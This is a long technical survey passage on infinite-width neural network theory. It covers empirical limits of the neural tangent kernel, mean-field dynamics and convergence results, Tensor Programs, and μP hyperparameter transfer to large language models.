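Some early evidence for linear behaviour came from training runs that stopped early. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) cites a 2019 test in which a wide residual network stayed close to its linearized version on CIFAR-10. But the network's training accuracy only reached a little under 80%, and a gap in test accuracy between the two seemed to open towards the end.

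Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the kernel through complete training runs. Their main example was ResNet20, a residual network with 20 layers, trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. They compared the kernel matrices $K$ and $K'$ from two moments in training with the distance

$$S=1-\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(KK'^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(KK^{\top})}\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(K'K'^{\top})}}.$$

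The distance is 0 if the matrices are equal up to an overall factor, and it grows as their patterns of similarity diverge. Dividing it by the time between the two moments, here 0.4 epochs, gives the speed at which the kernel changes. The kernel changed quickly at first, slowed within a few epochs and then kept changing slowly. The slowdown also appeared when the learning rate was constant, so it was not caused by lowering the learning rate during training.

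Fort and colleagues also measured how useful the changing kernel was. They trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, linearized it there, and then trained only the linearized version. Waiting three or four epochs before linearizing reduced the test error to a third or less of the initial kernel's. Waiting 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of the run, gave about the same error as full training.

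In another experiment, Fort and colleagues made two copies of a partly trained network and continued training them on different random batches. When they made the copies after the first two or three epochs, the parameters halfway between the two final networks also had a low error, so both copies were in the same low region of the loss. When they made the copies earlier, the two ended in different regions. Linearized training did worse than training the network itself during this early period, even when the network used an extremely low learning rate. The kernel approximation is therefore poor in the part of training that determines which region the network ends up in. After that, a kernel works well, but they could obtain it only by running the early part of training.

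### The gap widens with more data

A difference of a few points at one dataset size can be misleading, because two methods may improve at different rates as data are added. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured these rates for a small convolutional network, its empirical NTK at initialization, and its infinite-width NTK. They trained each to distinguish dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images and fitted its test error with a power law $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training images.

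| Method | Exponent $\beta$ | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | about 42 times |

The right-hand column follows from the exponents, since halving the error takes $2^{1/\beta}$ times as much data. Because these factors multiply, halving the error twice takes about 90 times as much data for the network and about 670 times as much for the infinite-width kernel.

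The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed its width from 64 channels to 16 or 1,024, and when they tripled the learning rate or cut it to a tenth, with exponents ranging from 0.262 to 0.333. These networks used the same parametrization as the theory, so each would match its kernel if it were wide enough. With the training set held at 4,000 images, the network improved with width at first, but then got worse, and its error moved towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Performance declined more in a similar test on photographs of house numbers, with only 1,000 training images and up to 4,096 channels. Geiger and colleagues' boundary implies this pattern for a network that becomes lazier as it widens.

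Changes in the kernel could account for the network's advantage. When Vyas and colleagues took the empirical NTK from a fully trained network and fitted it again to the same images, its test error was close to the network's own. But a kernel from a single training run was not enough for all larger datasets. Kernels taken after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images had scaling exponents of only about 0.10, so the kernel has to keep improving as the network sees more data.

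Vyas and colleagues also disputed the idea that the kernel changes quickly at first and then enters a slower phase. For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernel's performance was nearly constant, and the network behaved much like its linearized version. After that, the kernel's test error fell along a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. Each doubling of the training time therefore reduced the error by about the same proportion, which looks like a slowdown on an ordinary plot. They consider their measurements compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, so the disagreement is mainly about whether to call the early period a separate phase.

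### Is missing feature learning to blame?

Most researchers attribute the kernels' weaker performance to the lack of feature learning, but Sernau (2024) disagrees in *Infinite Width Models That Work*. Sernau argues that an infinitely wide random layer already contains neurons of every kind, so training the output weights can select the useful ones. Sernau proves that, if the random neurons cover all possible weights smoothly, any gradual change in the hidden weights can be reproduced by changing only the output weights. Freezing the hidden layer would then not reduce what the model can express.

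Sernau instead attributes at least part of the gap to the optimizer. Standard kernels describe plain gradient descent, but engineers usually train language models with Adam, which averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. Sernau derived a kernel for a variant called ADAM*, which averages the squared gradients over the width so that the calculation still works in the infinite-width limit.

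Sernau trained versions of a small six-layer language model for 40,000 steps on C4, a large collection of web text. Each layer normally contains a network with one hidden layer, and the versions differed in what replaced it. The standard kernel gave a higher loss than an ordinary network whose hidden weights were frozen. Neither can learn features in that layer, so something else must explain the difference. The ADAM* kernel closely followed the frozen network over a wide range of widths.

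This supports the claim about the optimizer, but it does not show that feature learning is unnecessary. That would require the kernel to match a network with trainable hidden weights. Sernau expects a match at infinite width but leaves the test to future work. The proof also concerns which functions a model can represent, while the case for feature learning rests largely on how many examples a model needs to learn them. The kernel in the earlier cubic example could represent its target too, but needed on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn it. Sernau argues that gradient descent on the output weights stops only where no beneficial change remains, but this argument is about the training loss, and kernels already fit their training data.

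The optimizer cannot explain the earlier results on images either. Vyas and colleagues trained the network and both kernels using stochastic gradient descent with momentum (an average over recent gradients) and the same settings. Without momentum, the network's exponent was 0.310, still well above the infinite-width kernel's 0.213. Comparisons that give only the network a better optimizer probably exaggerate how much fixed features hurt performance, but a substantial gap remains when the network and kernel use the same optimizer.

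### A test on the kernel's own data

In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) chose a task for which the kernel should be ideal, drawing the labels at random from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. They ran 50 trials, each with 1,000 15-dimensional inputs, and used two thirds of the inputs for training. To suit the theory, they used hidden layers of 10,000 neurons and trained with a small learning rate for 3,000 or 6,000 epochs.

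The root-mean-square prediction error was 0.207 for networks with one hidden layer and 0.192 for those with two. Most versions of the NTK had an error of about 0.063. An unrelated kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs had an error of 0.104, closer to the networks' error than that of any NTK. Adding a layer reduced the networks' error by about 7% but hardly changed that of most NTKs.

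Liu and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind the equivalence may be too strong to satisfy in practice. The theorem applies to networks that start with outputs near zero and train to convergence, so their result does not contradict it. The slowest eigenmodes may need far more than a few thousand epochs to converge, and a single network also keeps part of its random initial function on new inputs. The experiment does not separate these two possible causes, but it shows that a width of 10,000 and a small learning rate do not guarantee that a network will match its kernel.

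Liu and colleagues also found it suspicious that the NNGP kernel did as well as the NTK, because the NNGP describes an untrained network. But regression with the NNGP kernel learns from the data, since it corresponds to training the output weights. Lee and colleagues had seen the two kernels perform similarly on photographs.

### Where the kernel is a good guide

Vyas and colleagues note that a network matches its kernel when its width is much larger than the number of training examples, but nearly all practical networks are trained on far more examples than they have neurons per layer. The approximation is therefore best for small training sets, and for the average of many fully connected networks. For convolutional image classifiers, the kernel's predicted accuracy can be within a few percentage points of the network's at one dataset size, but the kernel underestimates how much the network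 gains from more data. The initial kernel describes about the first half-epoch of training well. Linear theory works again late in training if it uses a kernel measured from the partly trained network, but obtaining that kernel requires running much of the training that the theory was supposed to predict.

A rough approximation might still help engineers choose between designs. Arora and colleagues fitted their kernels to only 2,000 images and obtained accuracies of 41% to 52%, which correlated strongly with those of the fully trained networks. They suggested searching for good architectures with kernels fitted to small datasets like this. Pooling improved the accuracy of both the kernels and the networks, but the kernel results did not predict how much the networks without pooling would gain from additional layers.

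## What does the mean-field limit describe, and why is it harder to solve?

In the spring of 2018, at almost the same time as the neural tangent kernel appeared, four groups independently worked out a different infinite-width limit for networks with one hidden layer, in which the neurons do move. This section relies mainly on *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) and *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018). Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden published a closely related analysis, as did Sirignano and Spiliopoulos. The name "mean-field" comes from physics, where it describes a system of many particles in which each particle responds to the average effect of all the others.

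### From a list of neurons to a distribution

The mean-field limit puts the factor $1/m$ in front of the sum:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

The gradient for each neuron is then of order $1/m$, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to $m$ to keep each neuron's speed independent of the width.

The order of the neurons makes no difference to the output. All that matters is how many neurons have which parameters, so one can replace the list of neurons with a distribution $\rho$. For any region of possible values of $\theta=(a,w)$, which here stands for the parameters of a single neuron, $\rho$ gives the share of neurons in that region. As $m$ grows, the separate points merge into a continuous cloud, and the sum becomes an integral:

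$$f_\rho(x)=\int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\rho(da,dw).$$

The loss is now a function of the distribution, $R(\rho)=\tfrac12\mathbb E\big[(y-f_\rho(x))^2\big]$, where the average $\mathbb E$ runs over inputs $x$ and their labels $y$. This function is convex. Pooling the neurons of two networks in equal shares gives a network whose output is the average of the two outputs, so its loss is never higher than the average of the two losses. The earlier problem with swapped neurons also disappears, because swapping two neurons leaves the distribution unchanged.

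Convexity alone does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a global minimum, however, because it cannot remove a neuron in one place and insert it in another. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to a gas whose particles must move continuously. If the neurons occupy two separate regions, the share in each stays the same as long as the regions remain separate.

The direction in which a neuron travels depends on the function

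$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=-\mathbb E\big[(y-f_\rho(x))\,a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big].$$

It is low where a neuron's contribution matches the error that the whole network still makes. Gradient descent moves each neuron downhill on $\Psi$, with velocity $-\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)$, where $\rho_t$ is the distribution at time $t$ and $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to $\theta$. Since neurons neither appear nor vanish, their density at a point changes only through the flow in and out:

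$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which the density at $\theta$ changes. The divergence $\nabla\cdot$ on the right measures the net flow into that point. This is a partial differential equation because it involves derivatives in both time and the parameters. Mathematicians call its solution a Wasserstein gradient flow, meaning steepest descent on the loss, where the distance between two distributions depends on how far probability mass must move to turn one into the other.

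Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that the equation already holds for gradient flow at finite width, with $\rho_t$ made up of $m$ separate points. The width affects the evolution of $\rho_t$ only through the starting distribution.

### Neurons that turn towards a feature

Suppose an input consists of two independent standard normal numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its label is $x_1^2$. Each neuron squares the weighted sum of its inputs, and all output weights stay at 1. A constant added to the output keeps the average error at zero. At the start, the neurons' weight vectors have length 1 and point evenly in all directions.

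Apart from the constant, the output is $p\,x_1^2+q\,x_2^2$, where $p$ is the average of $w_1^2$ over the neurons and $q$ is the average of $w_2^2$. The network has learned the task when $p=1$ and $q=0$. Computing $\Psi$ gives the motion of each neuron:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=4(1-p)\,w_1,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=-4q\,w_2.$$

Each neuron's weights grow along the direction that matters and shrink along the other, at rates that depend on averages over all the neurons. These averages, $p$ and $q$, follow $dp/dt=8p(1-p)$ and $dq/dt=-8q^2$. Starting from $p=q=\tfrac12$, the solutions are $p=1/(1+e^{-8t})$ and $q=1/(2+8t)$.

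| Time $t$ | $p$ | $q$ | Angle to the $x_1$ axis of a neuron that starts at 45° | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45° | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 28° | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 18° | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.012 | 6° | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.0012 | 2° | 0.000003 |

The neurons gather around the $x_1$ axis, but the last part of the error disappears slowly. The force that shrinks $q$ is proportional to $q$, so the error falls as $1/t^2$ rather than exponentially. The linearized version of this network would fit the target faster, with an error of $e^{-8t}$, or about 0.0003 at $t=1$, but its features would remain those of the randomly oriented neurons.

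Mei and colleagues tested the theory on a larger problem of this kind. Each input had 320 values and came from one of two classes, which differed only in how widely their inputs varied along 60 directions. A network of 800 ReLU neurons reached a very small error after several long periods of almost no progress, and a numerical solution of the mean-field equation reproduced this pattern. For a simpler type of neuron and large input dimension $d$, they proved that the network comes close to the lowest possible error with a number of examples proportional to $d$, regardless of the network's width.

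The equation can also predict when training will fail. When Mei and colleagues used neurons whose response first falls and then rises, training ended with either a low or a high error depending on the size of the initial weights, and the equation predicted both outcomes.

### A guarantee with an "if"

In the small example, training would fail if every neuron started exactly on the $x_2$ axis, because $p$ would start at 0 and, by its equation, stay there. Chizat and Bach proved that, under fairly general conditions, such failures can't happen if the neurons' starting values are varied enough.

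Their theorem requires the loss to be a smooth, convex function of the network's output, as squared loss is, and each neuron's contribution to be homogeneous, so that multiplying all of the neuron's parameters by $c$ multiplies its contribution by $c^2$. The initial neurons must cover every direction of parameter space, in the sense that every continuous path from a small sphere around the origin to a larger one meets them. A further technical condition excludes certain pathological functions. Under these conditions, if the distribution $\rho_t$ converges as training continues, its limit is a global minimum, meaning that no other distribution of neurons has a lower loss. A second version of the theorem covers sigmoid neurons, whose response levels off for large inputs.

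The proof relies on the fact that $\Psi$ is nonnegative everywhere at a global minimum. If the current distribution is not optimal, $\Psi$ is negative in some direction. Because of homogeneity, it becomes more negative further out in that direction, so any neurons there keep growing and eventually affect the output. The initialization condition ensures that there are neurons in that direction, and Chizat and Bach show that training preserves this coverage.

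A finite number of neurons cannot cover every direction, so the theorem applies only in the limit. It also doesn't apply directly to ordinary ReLU neurons, because the kink in their response keeps the flow from being properly defined. Chizat and Bach handle this by replacing each weight with its signed square. More seriously, they could not prove that the flow converges, although they considered non-convergence unlikely. The theorem also gives no rate, so it doesn't show how long to train or how many neurons to use. In one of their experiments, with two-dimensional inputs and labels generated by four ReLU neurons, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

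Convergence rates for smooth targets of this kind came eight years later. In *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) proved one for infinitely wide ReLU networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. For inputs on a circle, the loss falls at least as fast as $t^{-(\gamma+2)}$, up to a constant, where $\gamma\ge1$ measures the smoothness of the starting distribution. The target must also correspond to a smooth distribution with neurons in every direction, and the initial loss must be below some threshold.

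In simulations with 800 neurons, Chizat and colleagues saw convergence from starting points that the theorem does not cover. But they also cite finite ReLU networks with poor local minima, which suggest that a clean result may have to be restricted to nearby starting points.

### Noise gives a rate, at a price

Mei and colleagues found a more general guarantee by changing the training method. Noisy gradient descent adds a small random kick to every neuron at each step, along with some weight decay. In the infinite-width limit this becomes mean-field Langevin dynamics:

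$$\frac{\partial\rho_t}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\Big(\rho_t\,\nabla\big(\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)+\tfrac{\nu}{2}\|\theta\|^2\big)\Big)+\tau\,\Delta\rho_t.$$

Here $\nu$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $\tau$, the temperature, is the strength of the noise. The Laplacian $\Delta$ describes diffusion, the process that spreads a drop of ink through water. Diffusion carries neurons into every region, so no region stays empty permanently.

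The dynamics no longer minimize the loss alone. They minimize the loss plus a penalty on large weights, minus $\tau$ times the entropy of the distribution, which is highest when the neurons are widely spread. This combined quantity has exactly one minimum, $\rho_*$, which satisfies

$$\rho_*(\theta)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac1\tau\big(\Psi(\theta;\rho_*)+\tfrac{\nu}{2}\|\theta\|^2\big)\Big).$$

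Mei and colleagues proved that the dynamics converge to $\rho_*$ from essentially any smooth initialization, in a time that does not depend on the width. The formula has $\rho_*$ on both sides, so it still has to be solved for $\rho_*$.

The noise leaves an error of up to a constant times $\tau$ times the number of parameters per neuron. To keep this error small, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs a temperature $\tau$ of order 1/1,000, and training is slow at low temperatures. Later work, including a 2022 paper by Chizat, showed that the distance from the minimum shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\alpha\tau t}$. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how easily the noise carries neurons over barriers, and it can be as small as $e^{-C/\tau}$ for some constant $C$. At a temperature of 1/1,000, training could take time of order $e^{1000C}$. Mei and colleagues had already expected the time to grow exponentially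 with the number of parameters per neuron in general, but noted that it stays short for some problems.

Low noise also allows neurons to learn features. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that depend on a few hidden directions of a Gaussian input. The entropy term favours spreading the neurons out, but at low temperature they cluster tightly near the hidden directions. This clustering has a sharp transition at a temperature of about 1.

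With $n$ examples and $M$ hidden directions in $d$ dimensions, the resulting prediction error is of order $Md/n$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. The result applies to the end state of training and assumes that the network's neurons have the right form for the target. Shang and colleagues give counterexamples in which the neurons have the wrong form and the network fails to adapt to the hidden direction.

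### How closely does a finite network follow the limit?

Mei and colleagues also bounded the gap between the mean-field equation and a network of width $m$. Up to time $T$, the gap is at most of order $e^{CT}\sqrt{D/m}$, where $D$ is the number of parameters per neuron, apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of finite step size. The bound grows exponentially with time because small differences between two distributions of neurons can compound during training. If $C$ were 1, training until $T=10$ would multiply the width needed to keep the same bound by $e^{20}$, or about 500 million.

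Noise can prevent this growth because it makes nearby distributions converge. Arnese and Lacker's *Sharp propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics, control, and games* (2026) determined the exact order of the finite-width error and showed that the bound holds for all time under strong displacement convexity. This condition requires the objective to be convex along paths that transport the neurons, which is stricter than the convexity described above. Chizat and colleagues note that the loss of a neural network typically doesn't satisfy it. Bounds without this condition exist, but Glasgow and Bruna observe in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) that they often just replace an exponential width with an exponential training time.

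Glasgow and Bruna bound the gap between the finite and infinite networks without relying on noise. Differences between the networks grow at a rate of at most a constant times $\sqrt{L_t}$, where $L_t$ is the loss of the infinite network above the lowest possible value. If $L_t$ falls quickly enough, the total growth over unlimited time is finite. If $L_t$ falls as $t^{-c}$ with $c>2$, the mean squared gap between the two networks' outputs stays below a multiple of $m^{-\min(1,\,c/6)}$ at all times, up to logarithmic factors. This rate is $1/\sqrt m$ for $c=3$ and $1/m$ for $c\ge6$. If the early phase of training is also short, the numbers of neurons, examples and training steps needed for a given accuracy are polynomial.

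The error in the small example above falls exactly as $t^{-2}$, so it just misses this condition. In general, we have to check how fast the infinite network learns. Glasgow and Bruna did this by simulation, using 32,768 neurons to approximate infinite width. All their targets appeared to meet the condition with 128-dimensional inputs, but the least smooth one did not with two-dimensional inputs.

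Another option is to analyze finite-width networks directly. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) proves that their training loss converges under noisy training. The proof uses a lower bound on the tangent kernel that continues to hold as the weights change.

### A linear equation and a nonlinear one

The tangent kernel has a place in the mean-field limit as well. The exact training equation, in which each example's error changes the output through a kernel, still holds. After the change in learning rate, the kernel at time $t$ is

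$$K_t(x,x')=\int\Big[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')+a^2\,\sigma'(w\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w\cdot x')\,(x\cdot x')\Big]\rho_t(da,dw).$$

These averages stay fixed in the lazy limit, so the equation has a closed solution there. In the mean-field limit, the errors move the neurons, and this movement changes the kernel that determines the errors.

| | Neural tangent kernel | Mean-field limit |
|---|---|---|
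| Factor in front of the sum | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ |
| Distance each neuron moves | tends to zero | stays finite |
| What the equation describes | outputs on the $n$ training examples | a distribution over $d+1$ parameters |
| Type of equation | linear (for squared loss) | nonlinear |
| Usual way to solve it | one system of $n$ linear equations | simulation |

The number of parameters per neuron makes the nonlinear equation hard to solve even numerically. With ten input values, each neuron has eleven parameters, and a grid with 20 points per parameter would need about $2\times10^{14}$ cells. To find out what a mean-field network will learn, researchers therefore usually have to follow a large sample of neurons, which amounts to training a wide network.

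Symmetry can simplify the problem. If the target depends on a single direction and the inputs have no preferred direction, Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that three numbers are enough to describe each neuron: its output weight, its component along the special direction, and the length of its remaining component. They report that a numerical solution confirms that the network learns the single-neuron target on which lazy training fails, and that the number of examples needed is proportional to $d$, but they do not give a full proof. This reduction works only because the researcher already knows how the target is built, which nobody knows for photographs or text.

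Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) note in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* that closed-form solutions exist for only a few large-scale limits, with the tangent kernel as the leading example. They add several new ones by expanding the loss in powers of time and summing the series. Their models learn to write a matrix, or a table with more than two dimensions, as a sum of simple products. The quadratic network above is closely related to the matrix case, and it was solvable only because two averages determined everything. Yarotsky and colleagues expect the method to extend to networks whose neurons apply polynomials, but a complete classification with explicit solutions is still an open problem for neural networks.

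### The other "mean-field" theory

"Mean-field theory" also refers to a separate body of work on deep networks with random weights. Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues developed it from 2016 to find out how signals pass through many layers before training. Its central equation is the layer-by-layer recursion for the covariance $\Sigma^{(l)}$ that also defines the neural network Gaussian process. Depending on the variance of the initial weights, two inputs become more alike or less alike as they pass through the layers. Differences between inputs survive to great depth only near the boundary between these cases, which helps engineers choose initial weights. This theory handles any number of layers but describes untrained networks, whereas the 2018 limit describes training in networks with a single hidden layer.

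## How was feature learning extended to deep networks, and what use came of it?

The mean-field scaling does not carry over directly to deep networks. At initialization, each neuron in the second hidden layer adds up $m$ terms with random signs, and the sum has a typical size of $\sqrt m$. If every layer divides its sums by $m$, only about $1/\sqrt m$ is left, and the signal fades further with each layer. In the limit, the network gets stuck at its starting point. Dividing by $\sqrt m$ everywhere preserves the signal but makes training lazy. A deep network therefore needs different scalings in different layers.

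Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (the paper also known as *Tensor Programs IV*), worked out which combinations succeed.

### A classification of infinite-width limits

Yang and Hu considered every parametrization in which the initial weights, multipliers and learning rate scale as powers of the width $m$. Layer $l$ has weights $W^l=m^{-a_l}w^l$, where $w^l$ contains the trainable parameters. Their initial values are Gaussian with variance $m^{-2b_l}$, and the learning rate is $\eta m^{-c}$. The standard parametrization, the tangent kernel parametrization and the mean-field scaling for one hidden layer are all special cases.

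Some choices are unstable, because the neurons' responses or the outputs grow without bound as the network widens. Others are trivial, because the output never changes. For the rest, the responses in the last hidden layer change by an amount of order $m^{-r}$. In a network with $L$ hidden layers, where layer $L+1$ is the output layer,

$$r=\min\big(a_{L+1}+b_{L+1},\;2a_{L+1}+c\big)+c-1+\min_{1\le l\le L}\big(2a_l+[l=1]\big).$$

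The bracket $[l=1]$ equals 1 for the first layer and 0 for the others. In the tangent-kernel parametrization, $a_1=0$, every other $a_l$ is ½, and all the $b_l$ and $c$ are 0. The formula gives $r=\tfrac12-1+1=\tfrac12$, so the responses change by about $1/\sqrt m$, as in the earlier estimate.

Yang and Hu proved that under every stable, non-trivial parametrization, either the network learns features ($r=0$) or its outputs follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel ($r>0$), but not both. The theorem assumes that the neurons use tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, and that the number of training steps does not grow with the width. It fails for some linear networks, so it is not true by definition.

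The result limits what a solvable theory of feature learning could look like. With feature learning, the current outputs and errors do not determine how the outputs change next, as they do with a fixed kernel. For example, a network at the start of training and a ReLU network whose neurons have all been pushed into their inactive range both output zero on every input, but a gradient step changes only the first network's outputs. Any equation for the feature-learning limit therefore has to track the hidden neurons. Yang and Hu also showed that adding higher-order terms to the kernel equation cannot produce one of these limits.

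*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the classification to optimizers such as Adam. With these optimizers, the fixed-kernel class becomes nonlinear, but pretraining still doesn't help networks in that class.

### The maximal update rule

A small example from *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows why the standard parametrization ends up on the kernel side. Take a linear network with one hidden layer and a single input value, $f(x)=x\sum_j a_jw_j$. In the standard parametrization, the $w_j$ start with variance 1 and the $a_j$ with variance $1/m$. A gradient step with learning rate 1 adds $s\,w_j$ to each $a_j$ and $s\,a_j$ to each $w_j$, where $s$ is the input times the error. The new output is

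$$x\Big[(1+s^2)\sum_j a_jw_j+s\sum_j w_j^2+s\sum_j a_j^2\Big].$$

With 10,000 neurons, $\sum_j w_j^2$ is about 10,000 and $\sum_j a_j^2$ is about 1, so the output jumps by roughly $10{,}000\,sx$. Dividing the learning rate by 10,000 reduces the output weights' contribution to a reasonable $sx$. But the hidden weights then contribute only $sx/10{,}000$, so the output layer does nearly all the learning.

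The remedy is to give each layer its own scaling. Suppose the $a_j$ start with variance $1/m^2$, the learning rate is $m$ for the hidden weights and $1/m$ for the output weights. Both layers then contribute about $sx$ at any width, and each $w_j$ moves by an amount of order 1. This is the maximal update parametrization, or μP. For deeper networks with $d$ input values, the rule is:

| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
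|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance, standard | $1/d$ | $1/m$ | $1/m$ |
| Initial variance, μP | $1/d$ | $1/m$ | $1/m^2$ |
| Learning rate for gradient descent, μP | $\eta m$ | $\eta$ | $\eta/m$ |
| Learning rate for Adam, μP | $\eta$ | $\eta/m$ | $\eta/m$ |

The standard parametrization uses the same learning rate for every layer. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also need their attention scores scaled differently. With a single hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

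Yang and Hu proved that μP is the only stable parametrization of this form in which every layer learns as much as it can while the responses and outputs stay bounded.

### Computing the limit

Yang had developed a technique called Tensor Programs for deriving such limits. A researcher writes the training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications, functions applied to each neuron, and averages over neurons. In a wide network, the neurons of a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, so a fixed set of rules can translate each operation on the network into an operation on these distributions. The translation is difficult because gradient descent uses each weight matrix twice, once to pass signals forward and once, transposed, to pass errors back. This creates correlations, which the rules account for with an extra term.

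The technique applies to practically any architecture, but the result is hard to evaluate because most of the averages have no closed formula. Even for neurons that apply a polynomial, the degree of the expressions doubles with each training step, so the computation required grows exponentially. Yang and Hu could compute the training of nonlinear networks for only a few steps.

For realistic data they used linear networks with one hidden layer, whose limit is cheap to compute. Word2Vec is an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. Yang and Hu trained it on Wikipedia text and tested it on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?". The percentages of correct answers were:

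| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | Infinite width, μP | Infinite width, fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 (71,291 words) | 41.6% | 42.6% | 43.3% | 0% |
| fil9 (142,276 words) | 54.2% | 55.7% | 56.5% | 0% |

The kernel scores zero because its word representations stay random, which makes each answer a guess from the whole vocabulary.

The other test used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After pretraining on many small tasks, the model was given one example each of five new characters and had to classify further examples. A linear network with 8 neurons was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 41.7% for its fixed-kernel limit and 20% for guessing. The μP limit also clearly outperformed the kernels of ReLU networks, so learned features helped more than nonlinearity on this task.

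These experiments show that an infinitely wide network can learn useful features, but they do not make the limit a practical way to predict how a deep nonlinear network trains.

### Settings that carry over from small networks

μP became useful for a different reason. Before training, engineers have to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. Trying many combinations on a very large model is too expensive, and the best choice for a small model usually does not suit a large one.

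*Tensor Programs V* explains the idea with a simpler problem. Suppose we want the best multiplier $c$ for a sum of $m$ independent random numbers, where "best" depends on the distribution of the result. The sum grows like $\sqrt m$, so the best $c$ shrinks as $m$ increases. But if we write $c=\alpha/\sqrt m$, the best $\alpha$ converges to a fixed value, so we can find it with a moderate $m$ and reuse it for a much larger one. Similarly, μP rescales the hyperparameters so that their best values converge as the network gets wider. They must all be scaled correctly together, because adjusting only the overall learning rate leaves some layers learning too fast and others too slowly.

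In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard parametrization, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. With μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192.

The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The experimenters reduced its width from 4,096 to 256, which left a proxy with about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller. They searched for good settings on the proxy and copied them to the full model without any further tuning. The search cost 7% as much as pretraining the full model. The results included:

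| Test | 6.7B with μP | 6.7B, original settings re-run | 6.7B as published | 13B as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples given | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

Overall, the model was comparable to the published model of twice its size. However, the re-run mistakenly used a different form of attention from the μP model. The experimenters also trained the μP model with 32-bit arithmetic because of numerical problems, whereas the others used 16-bit. Some of the improvement may come from these differences. The savings are clearer in the paper's machine translation and BERT experiments, where copying settings from a small model in the standard parametrization made training diverge,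 while copying them with μP matched or beat the baselines.

The method does not cover settings that control overfitting, because their best values also depend on the amount of data. The evidence that settings transfer between networks of different depth was only experimental.

Transfer is useful only if the best settings converge at a small width where the network's function has not yet converged. If the function had converged too, the large network would be unnecessary. The experiments show that such widths exist, but *Tensor Programs V* leaves the reason as an open question.

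### When transfer holds, and why

Developers adopted μP widely. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used variants of it. The paper adds that Meta's Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP and that configuration files suggest xAI's Grok-2 used μP. *Summer-22B* (2026) describes a video model whose settings were transferred from 30 million parameters to 1 billion, and from 1,000 training steps to 100,000, with minimal adjustment.

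A formal proof came later. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines transfer to mean that the best learning rate converges to a positive constant as width grows, and notes that earlier arguments for this were heuristic. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof covers linear networks, which are far simpler than the models that rely on the method.

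Kosson and colleagues found that transfer in practice happens largely for a different reason than the theory gives. μP assumes that each weight update lines up with the layer's inputs, so that the same relative update has more effect in a wider layer. For a layer 16 times wider, the assumed effect is 4 times larger, and μP makes the relative updates 4 times smaller to compensate. In language models based on Meta's LLaMA design, this assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the same relative update had about the same effect at every width, so μP's correction made the wider network learn too slowly.

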